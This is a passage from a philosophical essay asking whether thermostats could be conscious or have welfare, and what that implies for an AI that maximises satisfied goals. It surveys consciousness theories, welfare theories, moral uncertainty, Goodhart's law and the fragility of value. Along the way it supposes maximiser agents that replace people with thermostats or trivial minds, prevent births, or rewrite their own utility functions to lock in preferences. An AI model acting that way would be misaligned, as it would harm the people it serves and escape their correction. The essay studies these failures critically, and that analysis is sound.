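Aaronson does not mind if thermostats are slightly conscious, but he objects that some simple systems would be far more conscious than people. His main example multiplies a list of n numbers by a certain matrix, an operation closely related to the error-correcting codes on CDs. Every large group of outputs depends on every large group of inputs, so Φ is half of all the information the system can hold. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thinks existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for the human brain, even though the system does nothing that anyone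 would call intelligent.

Tononi accepted the conclusion. In a reply that Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate is a circuit that turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Aaronson calculates that Φ for such a grid grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, so a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any brain. Φ stays tiny for a line of gates, however long it is.

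Tononi argued that we should test a theory of consciousness against established facts about the brain rather than common sense, which once made it seem obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects consciousness. His theory can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. He also argued that when we look at a blank wall, we are immediately aware of countless locations and the distances between them. He thinks a grid has the right causal structure to produce this experience of space.

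Aaronson replied that we need some clear cases to know what the word "consciousness" refers to. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would throw away the thermometer. Searle treated the thermostat's lack of beliefs as a clear case of the same kind. Aaronson also found Tononi's use of the cerebellum inconsistent. If we cannot assume that a grid is unconscious, we cannot assume that the cerebellum is unconscious either, because it might have an experience that its owner knows nothing about. Also, the fact that we have an experience when we look at a wall does not mean that the wall has one.

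Barrett and colleagues offer Tononi a better defence. They argue that how much consciousness a system has depends on how varied its experience is and how it changes, as well as on its Φ at one moment. A grid whose gates all stay off would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, without even a sense of time passing. This makes the conclusion less extreme, although they admit that it is still counterintuitive for an inactive grid to have any experience.

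The dispute affects the designers in the thermostat case, who might try to protect people by weighting each goal by the Φ of the system that has it. On Aaronson's version of the measure, a million gates in a single grid would have a Φ of roughly 1,000, but a million elements arranged in pairs that copy each other would have a total Φ of 1,000,000. An agent maximising the weighted sum would have a reason to build many such pairs and give each one a goal. On later versions, Φ can grow much faster with size, so the agent might prefer one vast grid. On either version, the weighting gives the agent no particular reason to keep people.

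### What other theories imply

The other main theories are mostly about human and animal brains. Their supporters have rarely needed to discuss thermostats, but we can still work out what the theories probably imply about them.

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. A thermostat has one signal and one process that uses it, so there are no other processes to broadcast to. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system also represents that state. A thermostat may represent the temperature, but it does not represent itself as doing so. In recurrent processing theory, experience lies in feedback within the brain's sensory areas, and a basic thermostat has no feedback within its sensing.

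Each of these requirements has a minimal version that a slightly better device could meet. An engineer could let a thermostat's reading control a fan, a display and an alarm as well as the heater, or add a component that checks whether the sensor is working. Few supporters of these theories would accept that such a device was conscious, so they need to say how much broadcasting or self-monitoring is enough. Chalmers has the same problem with his own suggestion that experience goes with information available for "global control", a concept he considers too vague for a basic law of nature.

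Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers usually describe it, exists, and try to explain why people are convinced that they have it. According to the attention schema theory, for example, a brain attributes awareness to itself because it has a simplified model of its own attention. A thermostat has no attention to model and makes no judgements about its inner life, so it lacks even the illusion of consciousness. *Function and Phenomenology* argues instead that experience is real but identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour. A thermostat also carries information and controls behaviour, so whether it is conscious on this view depends on which functions are identical to experience.

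Biological theories connect experience with life. Some relate feeling to homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood chemistry within safe limits. Thermostats are often used to illustrate homeostasis, but a thermostat regulates a room and has no body to keep alive. It will not die if the room falls to 5°C, and it does not repair itself or find energy. Other biological theories set a higher standard. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for an open-ended ability to learn by association, and Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt look for detailed sensory maps in the nervous system. At the other extreme, some researchers attribute sentience to single cells, which are alive but, like thermostats, have no neurons.

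Panpsychists can say that the matter in a thermostat has experience, but this need not make the thermostat conscious as a whole. The agent in the thermostat case would add little of this experience to the world by making metal into thermostats, because the metal would already have had it.

| Theory | What experience requires | Does an ordinary thermostat have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Parts that affect one another in both directions | Only with feedback inside the device, and then minimally |
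| Global workspace | Broadcasting information to many processes | No |
| Higher-order | Representing one's own mental states | No |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback within sensory processing | No |
| Illusionism | Phenomenal consciousness does not exist | No |
| Biological | Life, and often learning or sensory maps as well | No |
| Panpsychism | Little or nothing beyond being physical | Its matter does, and perhaps the whole device |

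The number of theories in the table that exclude thermostats partly reflects what researchers have chosen to study, so we should not settle the question by counting them. Tim Bayne (2025), in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, recalls that he and Anil Seth listed 22 brain-based theories in 2022, and that Robert Kuhn counted more than 200 theories of all kinds two years later.

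### Testing the theories

Some evidence fits integrated information theory well. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into a person's brain and record the electrical response. The response is varied and spreads widely when people are awake, but is simpler and stays near the site of the pulse when they are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Doctors have used the method to assess unresponsive patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues stress that the score calculated from the response is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation of it, because Φ is undefined for a real brain. Other theories can also explain the results.

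The most ambitious comparison tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of both theories and neutral researchers, who agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as failure. The neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

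The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity by functional MRI in 120 people and by magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields, in 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. There were three main predictions:

1. Both theories predict that the contents of experience can be read from the brain area they emphasise, which is the back of the brain for integrated information theory and the prefrontal cortex for workspace theory. Computer programs could distinguish faces from objects using activity in either area. They could tell which way a face was pointing from the back of the brain, but there was little sign of this information in the prefrontal cortex.
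2. Integrated information theory predicts activity at the back of the brain for as long as the image is visible. The researchers found it at 25 of 657 electrodes there. Workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appears and another when it disappears. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the main analysis.
3. Integrated information theory predicts sustained synchronisation between areas at the back of the brain, and the researchers did not find it. Workspace theory predicts a brief link between the prefrontal cortex and areas that specialise in faces or objects. The measure they had chosen in advance showed no such link, but a second measure did.

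Both theories therefore failed important tests. But the predictions concerned where and when activity should occur in the human brain, and Ferrante and colleagues note that theorists could revise these details while keeping each theory's central idea. That central idea determines whether a thermostat could be conscious according to the theory. For example, a theorist could learn that experience depends on a different part of the cortex and still hold the same view about thermostats.

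Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige add that other theories share the failed predictions. Recurrent processing theory shares the one about the back of the brain, and some higher-order theories share the one about the prefrontal cortex. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to compare the same two theories next in monkeys and mice. These tests will extend the evidence only to other mammals.

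When no theory of consciousness is secure, researchers can use checklists of indicators instead. They have drawn up such lists for invertebrates and have replaced single scales of animal sentience with profiles of separate capacities. A comparable list for machines might include internal feedback, broadcasting, self-monitoring and flexible learning, none of which a basic thermostat would have. But a list is only as reliable as the theories behind it, and the agent could exploit the list just as it could exploit a stricter definition of a goal.

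### Control without experience

As far as we can tell from people, controlling something does not require conscious experience. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, select between competing actions by releasing one and suppressing the others, and they can do this without conscious access. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige also cite research showing that defensive behaviour and reward-seeking do not establish that a person or animal feels anything.

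This evidence is incomplete because researchers usually infer that there was no experience when a person doesn't report one. Chalmers suggests that if a thermostat has experiences, an "unconscious" part of the brain might also have experiences that the person does not. We could not rule this out by asking the person.

According to integrated information theory, a system's ability to control something doesn't determine whether it has experiences. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a network with internal feedback and a Φ of 0.76, and a larger network without feedback that has a Φ of zero but gives the same outputs for the same inputs over at least four time steps. Tononi and Boly similarly expect that computers may soon do everything people do without experiencing anything. Chalmers disagrees about computers, because he thinks any system with the same detailed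 organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. But he too considers a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. On either view, a device's ability to keep a room at 20°C cannot show that it is conscious.

We have no good evidence that thermostats have experiences, and most of the main theories of consciousness imply that they don't, but we cannot rule it out. Schwitzgebel argues that every serious theory of consciousness is both bizarre and doubtful, and that the reasonable response is to divide our confidence among many of them. Someone who does this will give a small probability to thermostats being conscious.

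Premise 4 can hold even if there is a small chance that thermostats have experiences, because it also matters whether a thermostat's experience improves when it gets what it "wants". On the 2014 version of integrated information theory, the minimally conscious photodiode has the same experience whichever of its elements are on, so a thermostat with the same wiring would feel no different at its set point than in a freezing room. Chalmers's thermostat would have a different experience when it stopped heating, but nothing in his theory makes that experience more pleasant than the others.

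## Which theories of welfare would approve of satisfied thermostats

Premise 4 of the thermostat argument, that nothing matters to a thermostat, depends on what welfare is as well as on what consciousness is. A thermostat might be conscious and still have no welfare. It could also have welfare without any experiences, if getting what one wants is good in itself and a thermostat wants something.

In 1984 Parfit divided theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division standard but argues for a more detailed one. A maximiser would build a different world depending on which kind of theory it followed.

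### Hedonism

According to hedonism, welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates this claim from an explanation that hedonists usually add, which is that pleasure is good because it is pleasant and for no further reason. Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, measured pleasures and pains by their intensity and duration. The welfare in a life is then roughly

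W = Σ (intensity × duration of each pleasure) − Σ (intensity × duration of each pain)

A thermostat adds nothing to this total unless being at 20°C feels pleasant to it. Only a subject capable of mental states can feel pleasure or pain, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some theories of consciousness imply that some thermostats have experiences, but they give no reason to think those experiences are pleasant. A hedonist can therefore accept premise 4 and still regard the thermostat world as worthless.

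A maximiser of hedonistic welfare would fill the world with hedonium, matter optimised for pleasure. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, the researcher Carl Shulman introduced the term in a 2012 essay. The related term utilitronium can also refer to matter optimised for other things utilitarians value, such as satisfied preferences. For someone who values satisfied goals of every kind, thermostats at their set point might be utilitronium.

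Hedonium could exist without happy people or any lasting mind. *Well-Being* counts pleasures within a life, but an agent that maximises total pleasure has no reason to produce the rest of that life. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* suggests that the agent would find the experience that yields the most pleasure per unit of computation and run it as many times as possible, perhaps as separate moments that belong to no continuing mind. LessWrong reports that some people welcome this prospect, while others take it as evidence that happiness is not the only thing worth wanting.

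Engineers might be able to make pleasures much stronger than any people have. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain why evolution may have limited the strength of pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, so it needs an intense motive to escape. No single meal matters nearly as much, because starving takes weeks. Boredom and tolerance also weaken repeated pleasures, but a designed mind could function without any of these limits.

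Many people doubt that a large enough quantity of simple pleasure can make up for everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty fulfilling years as a human and life as an oyster that feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's measure, a long enough oyster life must be better. If the human life is worth 1,000,000 units and the oyster enjoys one unit a year, the oyster life is worth more after a million years. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, so that no amount of animal pleasure could equal the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Mill's version would rule out a world of oysters, but a maximiser following it would look for the smallest mind that can enjoy Shakespeare.

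Hedonists also have to weigh pleasure against pain. Shulman uses the word dolorium for hardware that produces as much pain as possible, and argues that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient to produce. Simon Knutsson replies that this leaves out the resources needed to make the hardware, which might be fewer for pain. A traditional hedonist would accept a little dolorium in exchange for enough hedonium, while one who gives more weight to suffering would require much more hedonium for the same amount of dolorium.

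### Desire satisfaction

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes desire theories as the view that welfare is a matter of getting what you want. These theories owe much of their popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to the preferences people reveal in their choices. They also fit a common reaction to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person the experience of writing a great novel without any novel existing. Someone who wants to write a novel does not get what they want from the machine, however good it feels.

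A desire theory can apply to thermostats if it counts a desire as satisfied whenever the world matches it, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom note that we can attribute preferences to machines without settling whether they are conscious, provided that we treat preferences as part of a convenient explanation of intelligent, goal-directed behaviour. On the simplest desire theory, a thermostat that has a goal in this sense benefits from reaching it.

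But a maximiser might find something easier to satisfy than thermostats. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that want nothing more than for at least fourteen stars to exist, or for a certain red button to be pressed at least once. A thermostat needs the air to stay at the right temperature, whereas the stars already exist and one press of the button would satisfy any number of minds that wanted it.

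Desire theorists can try to exclude such cases by restricting which desires count. The restrictions usually respond to odd human desires:

- A brilliant mathematician wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. Some theorists exclude this desire as unreasonable.
- Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping for the stranger's recovery, and then forgetting the meeting. The stranger recovers years later. He found it implausible that this makes his own life better, so a theorist might count only desires about one's own life.
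- A person acts on a compulsion without finding anything attractive about the act. *AI Wellbeing* reports that the philosopher Chris Heathwood counts desires that involve "genuine attraction" and excludes mere dispositions to act.

A thermostat meets the restriction to one's own life, since its goal concerns its own temperature, and keeping warm is a reasonable thing to want. Heathwood's restriction excludes it, because a thermostat is disposed to switch on the heat but nothing suggests that it finds warmth attractive. The minds that want fourteen stars would be excluded only if they too lack attraction to what they want. Shulman and Bostrom expect that designers could probably give digital minds whatever emotions or endorsement of their own desires a theory requires.

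The blogger Brian Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, asks whether opening a window on a cold day violates the preference of a thermostat set to 22.5°C. He thinks people usually attribute preferences to agents, especially conscious ones. But he regards people and animals as very complicated thermostats, and if no minimum complexity is required, he finds it natural to give the device an extremely tiny weight. He suggests that thwarting ten million thermostats would probably be better than having one mouse shiver for thirty seconds.

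Such a small weight would change the maximiser's choice, at least with ordinary thermostats. Suppose a thermostat's goal counts one ten-millionth as much as a human goal. In the earlier resource example, where a person with 100 satisfied goals takes 1,000 units and a thermostat takes 0.01, the agent would make people. It would switch back to thermostats if it could make each one with less than a millionth of a unit. A device weighing a few grams would have to shrink to less than a milligram, which may not be difficult for an agent able to rebuild a planet. Tomasik would probably give the smaller device less weight if it were also simpler, so the outcome depends on whether the weight or the resources needed fall faster as devices shrink.

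### Changing desires to fit the world

Besides creating easily satisfied beings, an agent can change the desires of beings that already exist. *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* raises both possibilities for people. For a thermostat, changing the desire means moving the set point. If the set point S replaces the fixed 20°C of the earlier formula, the thermostat's satisfaction in a room at temperature T is

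U = −|T − S|

In a room at 12°C, a thermostat set to 20°C scores −8. Heating the room to 20°C raises the score to 0, but so does turning the dial down to 12°C. The agent in the thermostat world turns down the dial, which takes fewer resources.

Parfit's example of an addictive drug shows why the same method seems wrong for people. The drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but it creates a very strong desire for another dose each morning, and missing a dose causes severe suffering. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires over a life, an addict who always gets the drug gains 365 strongly satisfied desires a year, but hardly anyone would take this as a reason to start using it.

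A desire theorist can respond by giving priority to desires about how one's life should go as a whole. Most people want not to become addicts, and this preference outweighs the desires that daily doses would satisfy. The same change counts against an AI talking people out of their ambitions, at least if they want to keep them. But a thermostat has no desire about its existence as a whole, so none of its desires count against changing its setting. A new mind also wouldn't object to wanting fourteen stars if its designers had made it glad to want them.

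Another response is that value lies in the thing desired, not in the match between desire and world. If I want my daughter to recover, someone who makes me stop caring has not given me what I wanted. On this view, turning a thermostat's dial from 20°C to match the room does not help it, and creating a being with a satisfied desire need not do any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Aristotle, makes a related criticism of desire theories. We want to write a great novel because we think it would be good to write one, not because writing it would satisfy a desire. But if the novel's goodness explains why writing it benefits us, the theory has become an objective-list theory.

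### Objective lists

On an objective-list theory, several things are good for people, and at least some of them are neither pleasures nor satisfied desires. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and Shulman and Bostrom add achievement, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty. These theories differ on what belongs on the list and how much each item counts.

An objective list theory need not lead to a richer world than hedonism does, because an agent that maximises the sum of the listed goods can ignore most of them. If the agent gets more value per unit of resource from knowledge than from friendship, it will produce only knowledge. A device that stores simple additions and answers questions about them might count as knowing a lot. If the theory instead requires every good to be present, for example by multiplying the amounts together, the agent will look for the smallest being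 that has some of each.

Shulman and Bostrom describe how someone might break friendship down into constituents such as loyalty, an understanding of each other's personality and a shared history. These could then be recombined efficiently to give digital minds deeper friendships than people can manage. A maximiser could use the same analysis to make two small programs that keep records of each other and never break an agreement. A theorist who denies that this is friendship must say what is missing. The philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas measure achievement partly by how intricately a plan divides into smaller plans, so the maximiser might also make programs that pursue enormously intricate plans for trivial ends.

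Some theories connect welfare with a being's nature, following Aristotle's idea that a thing flourishes by fulfilling its purpose. Shulman and Bostrom allow that a digital mind's purpose might come from its creator's intentions. A thermostat's makers intended it to keep to its set point, so by that standard a thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 20°C is flourishing, and more completely than most people. The obvious objection is that being good of its kind differs from having things go well for it. A sharp knife is a good knife, but sharpening it doesn't benefit the knife. A defender of the theory therefore has to limit it to beings that have a good of their own, and premise 4 was supposed to establish which beings do.

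A hybrid theory avoids some of these results by counting a listed good only when the being enjoys or wants it. If the theory requires enjoyment, it excludes the addition device and the thermostat unless they feel something. If wanting the good is enough, the problems of desire theories return, because the agent can make a device that wants to know sums.

### Shulman and Wei Dai

Shulman returned to these questions in an online discussion about the moral status of AI systems, where Wei Dai challenged him. Shulman holds that an AI system's desires may matter even if it has no phenomenal consciousness. He accepts that people have feelings, but rejects a "magical" extra ingredient beyond the psychology that drives what people think, say and do. Without that ingredient, he argues, caring only about a being's inner states looks arbitrary. People also care about their children's welfare and about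 being remembered after they die. Many AI systems may care mainly about things outside themselves, and Shulman thinks it would be wrong to disregard those concerns.

Dai was not persuaded. He thought consciousness was the most plausible thing to care about impartially, though he was not very confident of this. If consciousness turned out not to exist, he would put much of his confidence in less altruistic views, such as egoism, rather than conclude that desires matter instead. On those views, other agents' desires matter only as a means to something else.

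Dai then described a short program that we can interpret as an agent that wants to print as many different prime numbers as it can and no other numbers. He saw nothing bad about switching it off or making it print non-primes. He asked what in Shulman's ethical theory would stop us from tiling the universe with such programs, or would prevent trillions of copies of a computer virus from outweighing everyone else. He urged Shulman to write the theory down precisely, because vague theories tend to look better than they are.

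Dai's prime printer example is the thermostat argument with a different device. A prime printer always has another prime to print, so it is harder to satisfy completely than a thermostat, but neither seems to be a being that anyone could wrong. The example is the biggest problem for the view that any goal matters as long as some system pursues it.

Shulman's paper with Bostrom contains part of an answer. They discuss methods that give every agent's preferences an equal say, and object that a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complex mind. They suggest looking at psychological complexity and at the emotional features by which we judge the strength of our own desires. This gives a reason to discount the prime printer, but it does not guarantee a world with people in it. Suppose a mind that takes c units of resource has welfare cᵃ. An agent with R units can make R/c such minds,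 so total welfare is

(R/c) × cᵃ = R × cᵃ⁻¹

If a is less than 1, the total is highest when minds are as small as possible, so the agent makes vast numbers of them. If a is greater than 1, it puts all its resources into a few giant minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient. Even if they were, much of the human brain processes things like fine visual detail, which have little to do with how much a person's life matters.

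In the same online discussion, Shulman said that most people have reason to oppose giving any form of utilitarianism absolute power, since most forms would then sacrifice nearly everyone alive. Someone can give weight to the desires of AI systems without wanting a maximiser to act only on those desires. Shulman's argument is a good reason not to build the agent in the thermostat case, but it doesn't answer Dai's question about the value of the tiled universe.

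### Requiring consciousness

The simplest way to exclude Dai's program is to count only the desires of conscious beings. In *Ethics without sentience*, the philosopher François Kammerer argues that if the mind is entirely physical, consciousness is probably less important than it seems. We care about a patient's pain during surgery, but hardly at all about any similar brain state that might remain, unfelt, under anaesthesia. This contrast seems obvious when we introspect. But Kammerer thinks that if consciousness is physical, introspection misrepresents its nature, so we should also distrust our introspective judgments about its value.

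The philosopher Leonard Dung defended the importance of consciousness in a 2024 response to *Ethics Without Sentience*, and Kammerer replied the same year. Kammerer's argument may prove more than he wants, because it seems to count against desires as well. Our confidence that desires matter comes largely from how it feels to want something and to be disappointed, so if introspection is a poor guide to the value of pain, it is presumably a poor guide to the value of desire too. An unconscious desire also seems no more important than an unconscious pain. Kammerer's argument gives us reason to be less certain that consciousness matters, but little reason to base welfare on goals instead of feelings.

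The requirement may also admit some thermostats that its supporters want to exclude. A thermostat with Chalmers's flash of experience would be conscious and have a goal, yet reaching the goal might feel no better to it than missing it. To exclude this device, a theorist has to require that the desire itself be felt, as Heathwood's genuine attraction presumably is. A maximiser would then do best by making the smallest minds that can feel a desire and have it satisfied. A world of such minds would be far better than one of thermostats if they enjoyed what they had, though it would not be very different from a world of hedonium.

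### Requiring more complex desires

Kammerer needs another way to separate important desires from trivial ones, so he proposes a scale on which higher desires matter more. The lowest desires belong to creatures, including bacteria on some views, that rate states of the world as better or worse through some basic sensing system. The highest belong to beings that want something to thrive in its own way and also want to go on wanting this, which is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called caring. Kammerer expects the scale to have many dimensions and to become more detailed as researchers learn about different minds.

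A thermostat would be at the bottom of the scale or off it, so this approach fits most people's intuitions. But it is hard to decide where to draw the line, or how steeply to increase the weights. A mouse in pain and a newborn baby probably have no desires about their desires, so a line high enough to exclude every simple machine could exclude them too. Yet Tomasik thinks that a mouse's pain matters to the mouse even if it never thinks "I wish this pain would stop". If the theorist uses weights instead of a line, then for every simpler device the agent might invent, the weight has to fall faster than the resources needed to build it.

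The agent could also build something that meets the highest standard but has very little else. It might make a program that tends a simulated flower, wants the flower to thrive and wants never to lose interest in it. If the program has no feelings, its devotion to the flower may seem no more valuable than a thermostat keeping a room at 20°C. A theorist who adds feelings to the requirements is again making welfare depend on consciousness. If the program does have feelings, we may have to accept that its life goes well.

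### Counting only existing beings

Most of these worlds arise because the agent gets credit for creating new beings. Wei Dai's post considers an AI that counts only the people who exist when it makes a decision. In place of the sum of utilities of everyone who exists in a history of the world, the AI maximises

U′(w) = the sum, over people who exist at the time of decision, of the utility each gives to history w

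Killing these people to replace them no longer helps, because the replacements do not count and the victims presumably want to live. New thermostats do not count either. If we extend the rule from people to everything with a goal, thermostats that already exist do count, but their number is limited.

The rule has a different problem, which Dai calls time inconsistency. As people are born and die, the set of people who count changes, and so does the AI's utility function. An AI that can modify itself would notice that its future self is going to pursue different goals. By its current standard, it does best to fix the list of people now, replacing U′ with

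U″(w) = the sum, over people who existed at time T₀, of the utility each gives to history w

T₀ is the moment when the AI modifies itself. From then on the AI is consistent, but the preferences of the people alive at that moment determine the whole future. One reader of the post pointed out that many of those people care about future generations, so their preferences could protect people born later. The strength of that protection would depend on how much they care.

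Shulman and Bostrom object to the ethical view behind such a rule, because if we had duties only to existing people, we would have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people born later. niplav adds that the rule could prevent existing people from growing morally. An agent with a consistent preference has reason to want to keep it, so someone who satisfies all the agent's preferences may have to help it keep that preference. Yet we want people to be able to reconsider their values. niplav does not expect this to be a practical problem for people, whose preferences are rarely consistent.

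Counting only the preferences of existing beings might not prevent tiling. niplav imagines a preference for as many physical copies of itself as possible. If even one existing being has this preference, the agent has a reason to make copies, though other people's preferences might outweigh that reason.

### Denying that new satisfied desires are good

A theorist could instead let future beings count but hold that creating a satisfied desire doesn't make the world better, though frustrated desires make it worse. Adding a thermostat at its set point would then be neutral, and so would adding a mind that is happy about the stars. Parfit's drug example fits this view well, since an addict who always gets a dose gains nothing by having wanted it.

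People always have some frustrated desires. Suppose the agent's score is minus the number of frustrated desires in the world. A future with 1,000 flourishing people, each with 100 satisfied desires and one frustrated desire, scores −1,000. An empty future scores 0, so the agent would prefer it and might prevent births to bring it about. A rule against harming existing people could protect those now alive, but the agent would still rank a wonderful future below an empty one if it contained even one minor frustrated desire, such as someone's desire not to stub a toe.

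Shulman and Bostrom discuss weaker, asymmetric views on which we have strong reasons not to create lives that are bad overall, but no comparable reason to create good ones. These views accept creating a good life with a few disappointments. Because they judge whole lives, they need a standard for when a life is bad overall. They also give up the idea that a future full of happy people would be good because of the welfare in it, which is one of the main reasons people want humanity to survive.

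### A small chance that thermostats count

Since every theory and repair is open to dispute, a careful designer might give some probability to several of them. Suppose the designer is 99% confident that thermostats do not count and gives a 1% chance to a theory on which a thermostat's goal counts as much as a human one. In the resource example, a 1% weight still gives thermostats ten times the expected score of the people. An agent that maximises the expected total with these probabilities will therefore build thermostats, although it is 99% confident that the result will be worthless.

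This conclusion assumes that the agent cares only about the expected total and is not averse to risk. Making more thermostats does not reduce the risk, because either all of them count or none do. The conclusion also assumes that the theories share a scale, with one satisfied thermostat under the unlikely theory worth as much as one satisfied human goal under the likely one. If the unlikely theory gave a thermostat's goal only 1% of the weight of a human goal, its expected weight would be 1/10,000. That is below the example's threshold of 1/1,000, so the agent would make people instead.

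Changing how the agent deals with uncertainty has an equally large effect. For instance, if a risk-averse agent maximises the expected square root of the number of satisfied goals that count, the best split gives people about 91% of the resources.

| How the agent handles the 1% chance | People | Thermostats |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the expected total | 0 | 100 million |
| Maximises the expected square root of the total | about 908 | about 9.2 million |
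| Divides resources in proportion to probability | 990 | 1 million |
| Acts on the more likely theory | 1,000 | 0 |

Shulman and Bostrom favour a similar compromise between people and digital minds that benefit far more from resources. They consider giving 99.99% of resources to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Total welfare would be almost as high as if the digital minds received everything, and humans could still be far richer than they are today, because digital minds would enable astronomical wealth. The compromise depends on that wealth, since in the example 0.01% of the resources is 100 units, too few to keep one person alive.

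Someone can take a small chance of consciousness seriously without trying to maximise anything. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, Sebo and Long (2023) argue that people have a duty to extend moral consideration to beings with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. Someone could fulfil this duty by avoiding needless harm to these systems, without creating more of them. The question of how much numbers matter is harder to avoid with insects, because they already exist in enormous numbers and scientists increasingly think they may be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) discuss this problem in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books.

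The probabilities also affect what a maximiser makes. Suppose the designers conclude that an ordinary thermostat has one chance in 10,000 of counting. Thermostats would then yield an expected 0.01 satisfied goals per unit of resource, compared with 0.1 for people, so the maximiser would stop making them. But a thermostat with feedback inside the device might seem slightly more likely to be conscious. If it takes 0.02 units and has a 1% chance of counting as much as a human goal, it yields an expected 0.5 satisfied goals per unit, so the maximiser will make those instead.

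## Why a slightly wrong objective fails under strong optimisation

A designer who has thought about the thermostat world can write a better objective, perhaps one that counts only the felt desires of conscious beings. Premise 5 of the thermostat argument is that other objectives will be wrong in similar ways, and that strong optimisation will find the error. Nobody can test this on every possible objective, so several researchers have built mathematical models of an agent that optimises a proxy and worked out when the result is good and when it is disastrous. Much depends on what "slightly wrong" means. An objective can be off by a little everywhere, off by a great deal in a few places, or missing something.

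### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy when he described the law that now has his name. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants. New Zealand's six-hour target for emergency departments can illustrate all of them:

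- **Regressional.** A high score reflects luck as well as quality. If a ministry picks out the hospital with the highest score, that hospital probably gives good care, but not as good as its score suggests.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Shorter stays may usually go with better care, but a hospital where the average stay lasts two minutes isn't treating anyone.
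- **Causal.** The measure and the goal have a common cause, so changing the measure does not change the goal. Hospitals with more nurses may have both shorter stays and healthier patients. A hospital that shortens stays without hiring nurses gets only the shorter stays.
- **Adversarial.** Other people learn about the target and exploit it. Managers who know that the ministry rewards short stays add easy patients to the count.

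The thermostat case is mainly an extremal failure. Today, the goals that anyone would think of counting belong mostly to people and animals, so an increase in satisfied goals usually means that someone's life has improved. The agent then creates a kind of world the designers never examined, where nearly all the satisfied goals belong to thermostats. Designers can correct for luck by discounting high scores, but they have no data for correcting this failure because such worlds do not exist yet.

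### The fragility of value

In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile because it has many parts, and losing just one could leave a future worth almost nothing. His best-known example is an AI that has every human value except boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it for eternity. An AI that did not value contact with reality might put everyone into experience machines, and one that did not value consciousness might create a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything. Yudkowsky has also suggested that if we had an exact thousand-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of the resulting world would fall rapidly.

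Yudkowsky's claim that a future without boredom contains almost nothing of value is much stronger than the claim that variety matters. MacAskill, for example, values variety but still regards copies of a blissful life as far from worthless. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways for an AI's values to differ slightly from human values. Each example removes one value completely. An AI that cared about variety 5% less than people do would presumably still want a varied future.

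The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to state the general argument behind the examples in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the true one across familiar outcomes, but a powerful agent searches a far larger range of outcomes, where the two functions may be unrelated. If so, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function is no better by the true one than an outcome chosen at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the two functions stop agreeing.

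### Leaving something out

One explanation is that the proxy omits something that uses the same resources as the things it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. An agent receives a proxy that covers only some of these attributes, and it keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum:

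U = A + B + C + D

Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the attributes have to satisfy

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

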